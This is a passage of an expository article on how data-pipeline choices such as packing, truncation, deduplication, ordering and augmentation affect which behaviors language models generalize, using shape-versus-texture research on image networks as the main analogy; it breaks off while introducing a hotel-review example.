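# How data pipeline choices in language model training shape which behaviors generalize

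## From a text collection to training steps

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Before training, engineers run their documents through a data pipeline, a series of steps that turns them into the sequences the model trains on. They remove copies, join short documents, cut long ones and choose an order. They make most of these decisions for practical reasons, such as keeping expensive chips busy. But two models can fit the same documents equally well and still behave differently on new inputs. Such a difference must come from something other than the documents.

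Which behaviors a language model generalizes could depend on the network's design, its random starting weights, or the data pipeline. The reason to suspect the pipeline comes from image recognition, where the way researchers alter training images affects whether a network relies on texture or shape. This is harder to check for text, partly because a document goes through so many steps between the collection and the model.

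### Tokens, windows and steps

Models work on tokens, which are fragments of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one is split into several. Typical English text has four or five characters per token, according to *ModernELECTRA* (2026), a paper on compact text-classifying networks. The number of tokens in a text depends on the vocabulary. Of the six open models that *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents, the smallest has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens and the others about 250,000, so the smallest model needs more tokens for the same text.

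The basic training task is next-token prediction. At every position in a sequence, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training lowers the average penalty, or loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_{T+1}$ are consecutive tokens. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. No one has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token in it.

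The length $T$ cannot exceed the context window, the largest number of tokens the model handles at once. The window grew from 2,048 tokens in Meta's first Llama model to 4,096 in Llama 2 and 8,192 in Llama 3 (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *K2-Horizon* still pretrains at 8,192 tokens and later extends the window to 524,288 in most of its models.

Inside the window, information passes between tokens through attention. For position $i$, the network computes a score $A_{ij}$ against each position $j$, adds a mask $M_{ij}$, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. Position $i$ then receives a mixture of the information at those positions, in those proportions. The mask is 0 where engineers allow a connection and $-\infty$ where they forbid it, which makes the weight zero. The standard causal mask blocks every later position so that the model cannot copy the token it has to predict.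 Tokens outside the window have no score, so they can influence a prediction only if earlier training on them changed the model's parameters, the network's adjustable numbers.

A batch is the group of sequences the model processes before one update of its parameters, and each update is a training step. Four of the *K2-Horizon* models trained for 1.1 million steps, with batches of 2,432 sequences of 8,192 tokens each. An epoch is one pass through all the training sequences, but a document can appear more than once in it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) planned a single epoch of 5.93 trillion tokens for the open models in *Olmo 3*, and the data for that epoch contained some documents several times.

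Pretraining starts from random parameters and produces what the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a base model, which continues text but is generally not yet suited to any particular use. Post-training turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training and uses selected or synthetic documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and proposes one based partly on size, with midtraining typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. The smaller *Olmo 3* model went through 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining and another 50 billion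 to lengthen its context window.

Training stages overlap in the data they use. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data into midtraining, and *K2-Horizon* starts adding worked examples of agents using tools at the beginning of midtraining. A behavior that appears after post-training may therefore have originated much earlier.

### One article on its way to the model

Suppose a magazine article about the tide gauge in a harbor town is 3,000 tokens long, a little over 2,000 words. It introduces the abbreviation MSL, for mean sea level, around token 300 and uses it again without explanation around token 1,900. It gives a year for the gauge's construction around token 500, but the closing paragraph, near token 2,950, retracts that year as a mistake. The model has a context window of 2,048 tokens.

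A web crawler has picked up the article at four addresses. Two copies are identical, another has a different footer, and the fourth is a retelling in another journalist's words. Ettinger and colleagues clean their web data with three successive checks, which would treat these copies differently. A comparison of hashes, short codes computed from the full text, removes one of the identical pair. MinHash, a technique for estimating how much two documents overlap, catches the copy with the odd footer. A search for repeated strings of 500 bytes or more then cleans up boilerplate within the remaining pages. The retelling probably survives, because it shares facts with the article and few long strings. (On the real web, the three checks took the *Olmo 3* pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.)

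The tokenizer now turns the article into 3,000 numbers and appends a marker for the end of the document. Software then shuffles the documents and joins them into one long stream. By chance, a soup recipe comes before the article and a football report comes after it.

Then come the cuts. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026), a paper on an experimental architecture, writes out the usual rule. If the stream is $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and the window is $T$, training sequence $i$ has the inputs $s_{iT},\dots,s_{iT+T-1}$, and its targets are the same stretch moved along by one token, $s_{iT+1},\dots,s_{iT+T}$. The cuts fall at fixed distances, whatever document happens to lie there. One more sentence in the recipe would move every cut in the article. As it is, the article ends up in three sequences:

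| Sequence | Contents of its 2,048 places |
|---|---|
| A | End of the recipe with its end marker (1,248 tokens), article tokens 1–800 |
| B | Article tokens 801–2,848 |
| C | Article tokens 2,849–3,000, end marker, first 1,895 tokens of the football report |

The definition of MSL is in A and its later use is in B, so the model has to predict text about MSL without the definition in its window. The mistaken year is likewise in A, while its correction is in C. The model also loses context at the boundary between sequences, predicting token 801 from all of sequence A but token 802 from token 801 alone.

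The soup recipe, however, shares a window with the article's opening. Under a plain causal mask, the model can use the recipe when it predicts the first paragraph about tides, which is called cross-document attention. Intra-document masking blocks this by setting the mask to $-\infty$ wherever two positions belong to different documents. *Screening Is Enough* (2026) points out a smaller problem with the end marker. In sequence C, the model learns to predict the first word of a football report from the end of an article on tides, unless the engineers leave that position out of the loss. The paper's setup uses the marker only as the target for each document's last token, not as an input.

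Engineers can avoid some of this. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a training framework that would have cut documents at random whenever a sequence had space left over. To prevent that, the team split long documents beforehand, combined pieces that fit, and padded the remainder. A longer window also helps, but Freeburg (2026) calculates in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that *Moby-Dick* is still split into 35 fragments at 8,192 tokens.

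Finally, software shuffles the sequences. *Pico* (2025), a framework for research on small models, uses the same steps and window size. It tokenizes the text, cuts the stream into pieces of 2,049 tokens (the extra one supplies the last target) and then shuffles them. Shuffling documents before they join the stream randomly determines which texts become neighbors, and shuffling sequences afterwards determines when the model trains on each one. If sequence C comes up at step 3,000 and sequence A at step 90,000, the model trains on the correction long before the mistake.

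If training runs for a second epoch, the pipeline can repeat these sequences exactly or cut the text at new points. *YuriiFormer* (2026), a study of transformer variants, shifts the cut points by an offset between epochs and reshuffles. If the cut after token 800 moves to token 2,000, the definition of MSL shares a window with its later use. But the mistaken year and its correction cannot share a window wherever the cuts fall, because they are 2,450 tokens apart and the window holds 2,048.

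Each such appearance is a view of the content. For instance, the passage that defines MSL follows a long stretch of recipe in one epoch and 48 tokens of recipe in the next. The article itself hasn't changed, but the model can learn different things from the two views.

### Why the documents leave behavior open

Suppose that in a collection of letters, every one that opens with "Dear Sir" is a complaint and closes with "Yours faithfully", while every one that opens with a first name is affectionate and closes with "Love". The salutation and the tone both help predict the closing. Each is a regularity, meaning a pattern in the data, superficial or deep, that helps predict the target. A model that relies on the salutation will have the same loss as one that relies on the tone, both on these letters and on any others of the same kind.

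Given an affectionate letter that opens with "Dear Sir", one model writes "Yours faithfully" and the other writes "Love". This input is out of distribution, meaning that it differs systematically from the training data, and what a model does with such inputs is its out-of-distribution generalization. Both models fit the training letters equally well, so which one training produces depends in part on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some of the solutions that fit the data over others. A network that learns fixed phrases more readily than moods would probably go by the salutation.

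D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this situation underspecification and compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has a whole family of solutions. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, checked that the models did equally well on held-out data of the familiar kind, and then gave them stress tests, inputs built to probe a particular aspect of behavior. In every application they examined, from medical imaging to language processing, the models diverged on the stress tests. (They use "pipeline" for the whole training procedure, not just the handling of the data.)

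They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which a model becomes more accurate on the training data by learning the wrong thing. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have drawn on information missing from the photographs, so the most accurate model on those photographs had to use the marks. Better data would be the obvious remedy there. When good and bad solutions fit the data equally well, training may or may not find a good one.

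In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) forced several image models to rely on different features of the same data. They concluded that accuracy on familiar inputs cannot identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar ones, at least without further assumptions.

There is some theory about which solution wins. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, draw on results about Bayesian learning, an idealized procedure that weighs every possible setting of the parameters by how well it explains the data. Take two competing solutions $u$ and $v$, with average losses $\ell(u)$ and $\ell(v)$ on $n$ examples. To a good approximation for large $n$, the log-odds in favor of $u$ are

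$$n\,[\ell(v)-\ell(u)] + [\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)]\log n$$

where $\lambda$ measures complexity and is lower for simpler solutions. If both fit equally well, the left-hand term vanishes and the simpler solution wins. Real networks learn by gradient descent, a sequence of small corrections, and whether they share this preference is a hypothesis with some experimental support. What makes the formula interesting here is that $\lambda$ depends on the data distribution as well as on the network. A different presentation of the same documents could in principle change which solution counts as simple.

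If cuts often remove the salutation from the letters, many views will lack it, but the tone runs through the whole letter and can still help predict the closing. A regularity like the tone, which is present and equally predictive in every view of the same content, is constant across views. Training on the cut letters would probably favor the tone, but experiments would have to measure how strongly.

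### Pipeline choices and content choices

A pipeline choice changes how the same documents are presented, while a content choice changes which documents are in the collection or how much weight each kind gets. For example, cutting the tide-gauge article at token 2,000 instead of token 800 is a pipeline choice, but removing it or adding fifty more articles about tide gauges is a content choice.

Freeburg, an independent researcher, writes a stored document as $f(c)$, where $c$ is the content and $f$ is the operation that produced the version on disk. The model only ever trains on $f(c)$. For example, the printer of *Moby-Dick* in 1851 set long dashes. One digital transcriber turned 1,714 of them into double hyphens, and another turned them back. The two transcriptions contain the same novel but different tokens, and a catalog that lists the book by title would not distinguish them.

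Two midtraining experiments by Ettinger and colleagues show the effects of content and formatting separately. In the first, they compared data mixes of the same total size with and without instruction data and written-out reasoning. The average score on mathematics tests was 48.7 with that material and 43.1 without it. In the second, they kept one set of instruction data and varied its formatting. When they added special tokens marking the start and end of each chat turn, the score on a test of school mathematics fell from 49.4 to 0. The model had hardly lost its ability to do arithmetic, but it had learned from the formatting to scatter those tokens through its answers, and the grading software could no longer read them. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.0.

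Five steps make up the pipeline in the sense that matters here:

- Packing places several documents in one training sequence to fill its length.
- Truncation cuts a document so that its parts fall in different training sequences, or drops a part altogether.
- Deduplication removes exact or near copies of text from the training data.
- Ordering determines when in training each document appears, either at random or according to a curriculum, a deliberate order.
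- Augmentation adds altered versions of training examples, such as paraphrases of a text.

To isolate the effect of one step, an experimenter has to hold the documents, the model and the length of training fixed. Large training runs rarely meet this condition. Four of the models in *K2-Horizon* trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, the 3.7- and 36-billion-parameter models in one order and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models in another. Any two of these models that differ in order therefore also differ in size.

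Some choices are also hard to classify as pipeline or content. Deduplication is a pipeline step because it keeps every distinct text and changes only how often each one recurs, but if one kind of document has more copies than another, removing them also shifts the balance of subjects. Augmentation is even harder to classify. *K2-Horizon* appended up to five questions to each of its best web pages, such as how often the letter "g" occurs in the text, and used a program to compute the answers. Every answer follows from the page, so in one sense the content is unchanged, but such questions are rare on web pages. A paraphrase by another language model can change the content more, because it can introduce that model's style and mistakes. A result from augmented data is evidence about the pipeline only to the extent that the augmentation left the content unchanged.

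## How image augmentation affects whether networks use shape or texture

A cat in a photo has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so a network that labels it correctly could be relying on either shape or texture. Which one it relies on depends partly on how researchers crop and distort the training photos. People have since used this finding in arguments about how AI systems acquire values.

### The cue-conflict test

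To tell whether a network uses shape or texture, researchers need images in which the two conflict. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images with style transfer, which gives one picture the surface appearance of another. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The images cover 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and keyboard. The analysis leaves out 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category.

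The team showed these images to people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image by applying the same small filters across it. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photos sorted into 1,000 classes. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then clicked one of 16 icons. The instructions they received did not mention shape or texture.

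The score is called shape bias:

$$B_{\text{shape}} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

$N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number that match the texture. The score excludes answers that match neither. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a CNN from 2015 that researchers still use as a standard test model, scored 22.1%, and the highest of the four networks scored 42.9%.

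Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photo in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that an object's texture no longer helped to predict its class. ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, very different from its score when trained on the original photos, so the network's design cannot be the whole explanation.

They also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. It had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photos, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. So a network can do fairly well on ImageNet using only tiny patches, without learning what whole objects look like.

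Repainting a photo collection is unusual, though. Most training recipes for image networks alter photos in milder ways, mainly by cropping them.

### Can networks learn shape at all?

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture. They trained ResNet-50 and an older CNN, AlexNet, on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with some networks trained to classify the shape and others the texture. Besides the style-transfer images, they used photos with various kinds of noise, where the noise counted as the texture, and Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter. If small S's form a large H, the shape is H and the texture is S.

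The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. AlexNet learned shape faster and from fewer examples on the letters, which give the cleanest comparison because the best possible score is known and is the same for both tasks. The one exception was a network restricted to patches of 17 by 17 pixels, which learned texture better, as expected, since such small patches cannot contain a whole outline.

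This rules out the simplest explanation, but in these experiments only one cue predicted the label, while on ImageNet both shape and texture usually do. A network could still rely more on one cue when both predict the label, even if it learns each equally easily on its own.

Ordinary networks also contain more shape information than their answers reflect. Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained normally on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to their internal activity, then tested it on images whose shape and texture came from different classes. The classifier identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time from ResNet-50's last convolutional layers, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In AlexNet it identified shape more often than texture. The later layers lost some of this shape information. Training therefore affects which information a network uses for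 its answer as well as which information it has.

### What random crops do

The standard augmentation for image networks is the random crop. Each time a photo comes up in training, software cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of it and resizes the piece to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network trains on a different view of the photo in each epoch.

Hermann and colleagues suspected that random cropping makes shape a less reliable cue. A crop that covers 8% of a leopard photo is only about 28% as wide and as high as the original. If it falls on the animal's flank, it contains plenty of spots but no outline. The crop is still labeled "leopard", so the network can predict the label from the spots but not from the outline. Larger crops may include the head in one view and the hind legs in the next, so the visible outline changes between views while the texture stays nearly constant.

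They tested this by replacing random crops with center crops, which always take the middle of the photo. Shape bias rose in all four networks they tried:

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, center crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, center crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
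| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random cropping consistently contributes to the preference for texture, but most of that preference remains without it. With center crops, all four networks still favored texture, and ResNet-50 gave about 2.5 texture answers for every shape answer.

Center crops also reduce the variety of the training images, in addition to changing how visible outlines are. The network trains on nearly the same version of each image in every epoch, with the object always at the same size and position, and the drop in accuracy suggests that this lack of variety hurts learning. A cleaner comparison keeps the crops random and raises their minimum size. When Hermann and colleagues raised it in steps from 8% to 64% of the image, ResNet-50's shape bias went up and its accuracy went down.

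Their results with cutout, an augmentation that blanks out part of the photo, also bear on the mechanism. Like a small crop, cutout can remove part of an outline while leaving plenty of texture. Adding it to center crops lowered ResNet-50's shape bias from 25.2% to 20.3%, which fits the explanation, but adding it to random crops raised the score slightly, from 19.5% to 21.4%.

The other result comes from Exemplar, a training method that uses no class labels and teaches a network to represent different crops of the same photo similarly. If cropping pushes networks toward texture because crops of the same photo share it, Exemplar should push them further. ResNet-50 scored 14.4% with Exemplar and 21.9% with ordinary labels, as expected. But AlexNet scored practically the same either way, so the evidence for this mechanism is only suggestive.

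Random crops remain standard, but Chou (2026) found in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* that two widely used software libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow, sample them differently. PyTorch picks the crop's area uniformly, while TensorFlow picks its height uniformly, which makes small crops more common. If each crop must cover at least 8% of the photo, about 18% of crops would cover less than a quarter of it under PyTorch's rule, and about 30% under TensorFlow's. The discrepancy seems to have gone unnoticed for nine years. Two teams could therefore report the same augmentation and settings but train on noticeably different views.

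Chou also trained 522 networks to find the crop sizes that give the best accuracy. The best minimum crop size was 25% of the image or more for 30 epochs of training, but 5% or less for 300 epochs. Allowing very small crops therefore makes sense for long training runs if accuracy is the only goal. The earlier experiments suggest this would push networks toward texture, but Chou did not measure shape bias, and long runs usually include other augmentations that may push them toward shape.

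### Blur, noise and color

If random crops make shape less reliable, other alterations should make texture less reliable. Blurring a photo of a leopard smears the spots but leaves most of the outline. Random noise covers the spots with an unrelated pattern, and color distortion changes the color of the coat. Hermann and colleagues applied such alterations to a random half of the training images, keeping the usual random crops. Noise alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%, color distortion to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Rotating the photos by quarter turns, which leaves both texture and outline intact, made no difference.

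They then added the changes one after another, so each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it. "Shape answers" and "texture answers" are shares of all the conflicting images, and the last column gives accuracy on human-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
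| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + color distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + alterations on 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + 270 epochs instead of 90 | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

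The final network has the same design and training photos as the first, but it favors shape. This is about as close as such experiments get to isolating a pipeline effect as defined here, although the last row also changes the length of training.

The results on sketches make the increase in shape bias less impressive. Sketches have no natural texture, so a network that had become much better at using shape should also recognize them much better. Accuracy on sketches rose by more than seven points over the first three additions and then stayed roughly level, while shape bias went from 36.1% to 62.2%. The later steps evidently changed which cue the network follows when shape and texture conflict more than they improved its recognition of shapes in general.

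Hermann and colleagues found smaller effects from other parts of the setup. Replacing convolution with attention hardly changed shape bias (20.2% against 23.2%). SimCLR, a method that trains a network to represent different alterations of the same photo similarly, gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37.0%. But using SimCLR's augmentations with ordinary labels gave 40.4%, so the augmentations probably account for most of the gain.

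### Does shape cost accuracy?

In the table, higher shape bias mostly goes with lower ImageNet accuracy. A plausible reason is that ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar outlines, and its test photos have intact textures, so a network that has learned to rely less on texture loses useful information.

The cost is uneven, though. Color distortion, blur and noise together added 16.6 points of shape bias for 0.7 points of accuracy, while the last three steps added 26.1 points and cost 4.8. The ResNet-50 with SimCLR's augmentations had nearly twice the shape bias of its ordinary counterpart and was slightly more accurate, at 76.3% against 75.8%. (SimCLR's schedule runs for 1,000 epochs, which may have helped.)

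Some augmentations raise shape bias but lower accuracy, whereas a better network architecture can raise both. Hermann and colleagues compared 16 high-performing ImageNet networks trained with the same settings and found that the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias.

### Problems with the test

All of these scores depend on the style-transfer images, and Geirhos and colleagues themselves noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize. Hermann and colleagues pointed to data from the original experiments in which people were told to classify the images by texture and got only 14.2% right, compared with 6.25% for guessing. If people can barely identify the textures, their shape bias of 95.9% partly reflects that difficulty.

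Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise further objections in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. When style transfer copies the "texture" of a chair or a clock, it also copies color and pieces of contour. It covers the background as well as the object, so the texture cue takes up more of the picture than the shape cue. The icons that people clicked on were outlines, which may have nudged them toward shape.

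In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) report that the background of the test images strongly affects a network's measured shape bias. When they removed the texture from the background and left it on the object, ordinary networks gained about as much shape bias as other networks had gained on the original test from training on stylized images.

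Burgert and colleagues therefore dropped the conflicts and removed one cue at a time from ordinary photos. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photo into a grid of 3 by 3 pieces and shuffled them, and for local shape they used 6 by 6. A filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges reduced the texture, and conversion to gray removed the color. They then measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept:

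| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with reduced texture but only 28% on images with disrupted local shape. The researchers conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

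The comparison between those two numbers is weaker than it looks because the treatments differ in strength. By the team's measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about half the texture, whereas shuffling 36 pieces leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A network that depended equally on both would lose more from the shuffling. Shuffling also creates artificial seams. When the researchers pasted only the seams from an 8 by 8 grid onto intact photos, the standard ResNet-50 fell to 54%, but actual shuffling lowered it to 7%.

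Comparing different networks on the same treatment is safer, and the training recipe makes a large difference in that comparison. The standard version trained for 100 epochs with random crops and mirror images. The modern version has the same design but trained for 600 epochs, with augmentations that blend photos, paste parts of one into another and erase patches. The modern version kept 62% of its accuracy under local shuffling, more than twice the share that the standard version kept. Some of that advantage may come from practice, since, as the team acknowledges, erasing patches in training resembles shuffling them in a test.

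Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the formula as well as the images. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that identifies them in 80% and 20%, even though the second recognizes each cue ten times as often. The score can also rise only because a network gets worse at recognizing texture.

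This is a good reason not to interpret shape bias on its own, but the main augmentation result still holds. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the share of shape answers itself rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, while texture answers fell by half.

Kim and colleagues collected 6,000 images from 20 classes to replace the old test. People recognize ten of the classes, such as hourglasses, mainly by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries, have a distinctive texture. The images present a single cue as cleanly as possible. Agreement between people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for the new textures and 0.29 for the old ones. It was 0.98 for the new shapes and 0.73 for the old ones.

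The new score also takes account of near misses. If the correct class for image $i$ has rank $r_i$ among all the network's predictions, then the sensitivity to a cue is the average

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

over the $N$ images for that cue. First place counts 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The preference for shape is then $S_{\text{shape}}/(S_{\text{shape}}+S_{\text{texture}})$. By this measure a standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, practically neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old images.

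The two figures measure somewhat different things. The new images don't require a network to choose between shape and texture, so the score reflects how well it recognizes each cue alone. A network could recognize outlines and textures equally well and still classify by texture when the two conflict.

Kim and colleagues also compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. On the new images, recipes that distort texture, mix photos or explicitly reward shape shifted preference toward shape. On the old images, the explicitly shape-focused recipes showed no significant shift, while adversarial training, which hardens a network against tiny malicious changes to an image, shifted preference strongly. The team finds the new pattern more believable because it matches what they expected of each recipe, so citing it as fresh evidence that those recipes work is somewhat circular. Some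 of the groups also contained only three networks.

On the old images, they again found that more accurate networks leaned toward texture when the comparison was across training recipes, but toward shape when it was across network designs. On the new images, more accurate networks leaned toward shape in both comparisons and recognized both cues better. The apparent tradeoff between accuracy and shape preference may therefore be partly due to the old test.

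### Where current models stand

Newer models generally lean more toward shape than the CNNs of 2018, but less than people do. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original conflicting images to vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model and answer questions in text. Most had a shape bias between 52.9% and 73.8%. Rewording the question could lower one model's shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72%, so the preference depends partly on the task. The models tested, including GPT-4V and the first Gemini, are now old.

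The closest evidence for current vision-language models comes from *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), which tested open-weight models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families on seven conflicts between cues. None of the seven sets shape against texture, but the nearest combines the coarse layout of one photo with the fine detail of another. People went with the coarse layout 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0% of the time. The two Gemma 4 models leaned toward fine detail, while the InternVL models and most of the Qwen3.5 models leaned toward layout. A clear gap between models and people remains, although coarse layout isn't the same thing as shape.

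Language in training may be one reason for the shift since 2018. CLIP, which learned from captioned images, came closest to people in the tests by Burgert and colleagues, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked move toward shape on a small set of images whose shape and texture conflict. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), generative models, which learn to produce images as well as label them, rely much more on shape than traditional CNNs do. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift from training modeled on how human vision develops. These approaches change more than the augmentation, so they provide little evidence of how much of the shift comes from the augmented views alone.

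### Texture or local detail?

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues defined it broadly enough that a picture of many bottles side by side counts as bottle texture. A network that recognizes one small bottle in that picture would score as texture-biased, whereas Burgert and colleagues would probably say that it uses local shape. Either way, the standard ResNet-50 depends heavily on small parts and much less on their overall arrangement. It kept 83% of its accuracy when nine large pieces of a photo were shuffled.

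"Local bias" might have been a better name than "texture bias", and it fits the explanation for crops at least as well. A small crop of a leopard photo shows the spots and perhaps an ear, but not how the parts of the animal fit together.

The best-supported finding is that the training recipe can change which cues a network uses, even when its design stays the same. The original test and the suppression test both show this, and they have different flaws. It is less clear how much each ingredient contributes, because the modern recipe changes many things at once. Hermann and colleagues found that even a higher learning rate, which has nothing to do with the data, raises shape bias. The evidence for crops alone is a shift of roughly five to nine points on the disputed images. The 32 networks Kim and colleagues compared don't settle how much cropping contributes, because the baseline for all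 of them included random cropping.

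## What it means for a regularity to stay constant across text views

A small crop of a leopard photo often loses the outline but rarely the spots, which may be why random crops push image networks toward texture. Something similar could happen when documents are cut into training windows. A cut can separate a paragraph from the definition it depends on, while the last few words before a prediction are almost always in the window. The comparison fails at some point, and writing out the training loss makes it easier to see where.

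### The loss averaged over views

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, describe training on altered examples as minimizing an augmented loss:

$$\bar R_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mathbb{Q}}\big[L(\theta,\,gX_i)\big]$$

$X_i$ is one of the $n$ training examples, such as a photo with its label. A transformation $g$, such as one particular crop, turns $X_i$ into the view $gX_i$. The software draws transformations from the probability distribution $\mathbb{Q}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. A model with parameters $\theta$ has loss $L$ on a single view.

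At each training step, the software draws one random transformation per example and updates the model on that view alone, instead of computing the inner average over transformations. Chen and colleagues point out that this update equals, on average, the one that the full augmented loss would give.

A cue can lower this loss only in the views that contain it, so its total contribution depends on how often it appears and how well it predicts when it does.

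### Two cues compared

Suppose a learner must distinguish two equally common classes. A local cue, like fur, is visible in every view and right 90% of the time. A global cue, like an outline, is always right but visible in only a fraction $q$ of views. A learner that uses only the global cue has to guess in the remaining views, so its accuracy is $q+\tfrac12(1-q)$. This is 70% when the global cue is visible in 40% of views, well below the local cue's accuracy, and the two cues are equally accurate when it is visible in 80%.

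But a learner can also use both cues, following the global one when it is visible and the local one otherwise. If the local cue is equally accurate in both kinds of view, the learner's accuracy is $q+0.9(1-q)$, or 94% when the global cue is visible in 40% of views.

Training usually lowers a logarithmic penalty rather than the error rate, which changes the comparison. If each learner assigns the right probabilities, the average penalty (in natural logarithms) is about 0.33 with the local cue alone, $(1-q)\ln 2$ with the global cue alone, and $0.33(1-q)$ with both.

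| Learner | Accuracy, 40% visible | Accuracy, 80% visible | Penalty, 40% visible | Penalty, 80% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local cue only | 90% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Global cue only | 70% | 90% | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Both | 94% | 98% | 0.20 | 0.07 |

By this measure, the global and local cues, each used alone, perform equally well when the global cue is visible 53% of the time instead of 80%, because only the global cue, when visible, justifies complete confidence.

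Constancy favors the local cue if a learner has to choose one, but a capable model has no reason to ignore the other. A learner that uses both would classify a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as a cat, since the outline has never been wrong. The networks in the crop experiments mostly relied on texture instead. This may be partly because real outlines are less reliable than the one in this example. The networks also probably never learned to use outlines as well as they could have.

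One possible limit is the amount of data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that, in the Bayesian theory they draw on, a simpler solution can be preferred to a more accurate one when there are few examples. Here, using both cues lowers the penalty by $0.33q$ but requires a more complex solution. If its complexity $\lambda$ is higher by 100 (an invented figure), using the local cue alone is preferred until about 6,800 examples at 40% visibility and about 32,000 at 10%. So a rarely visible cue may just need more examples before it is worth learning. This assumes that $\lambda$ doesn't change with visibility and that gradient descent behaves enough like the idealized Bayesian procedure.

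### Constancy, frequency, simplicity and predictiveness

Constancy is only one of several properties that could lead a model to rely on a cue. Suppose a model has to predict whether a hotel review will end with a recommendation or a warning, and consider four cues:

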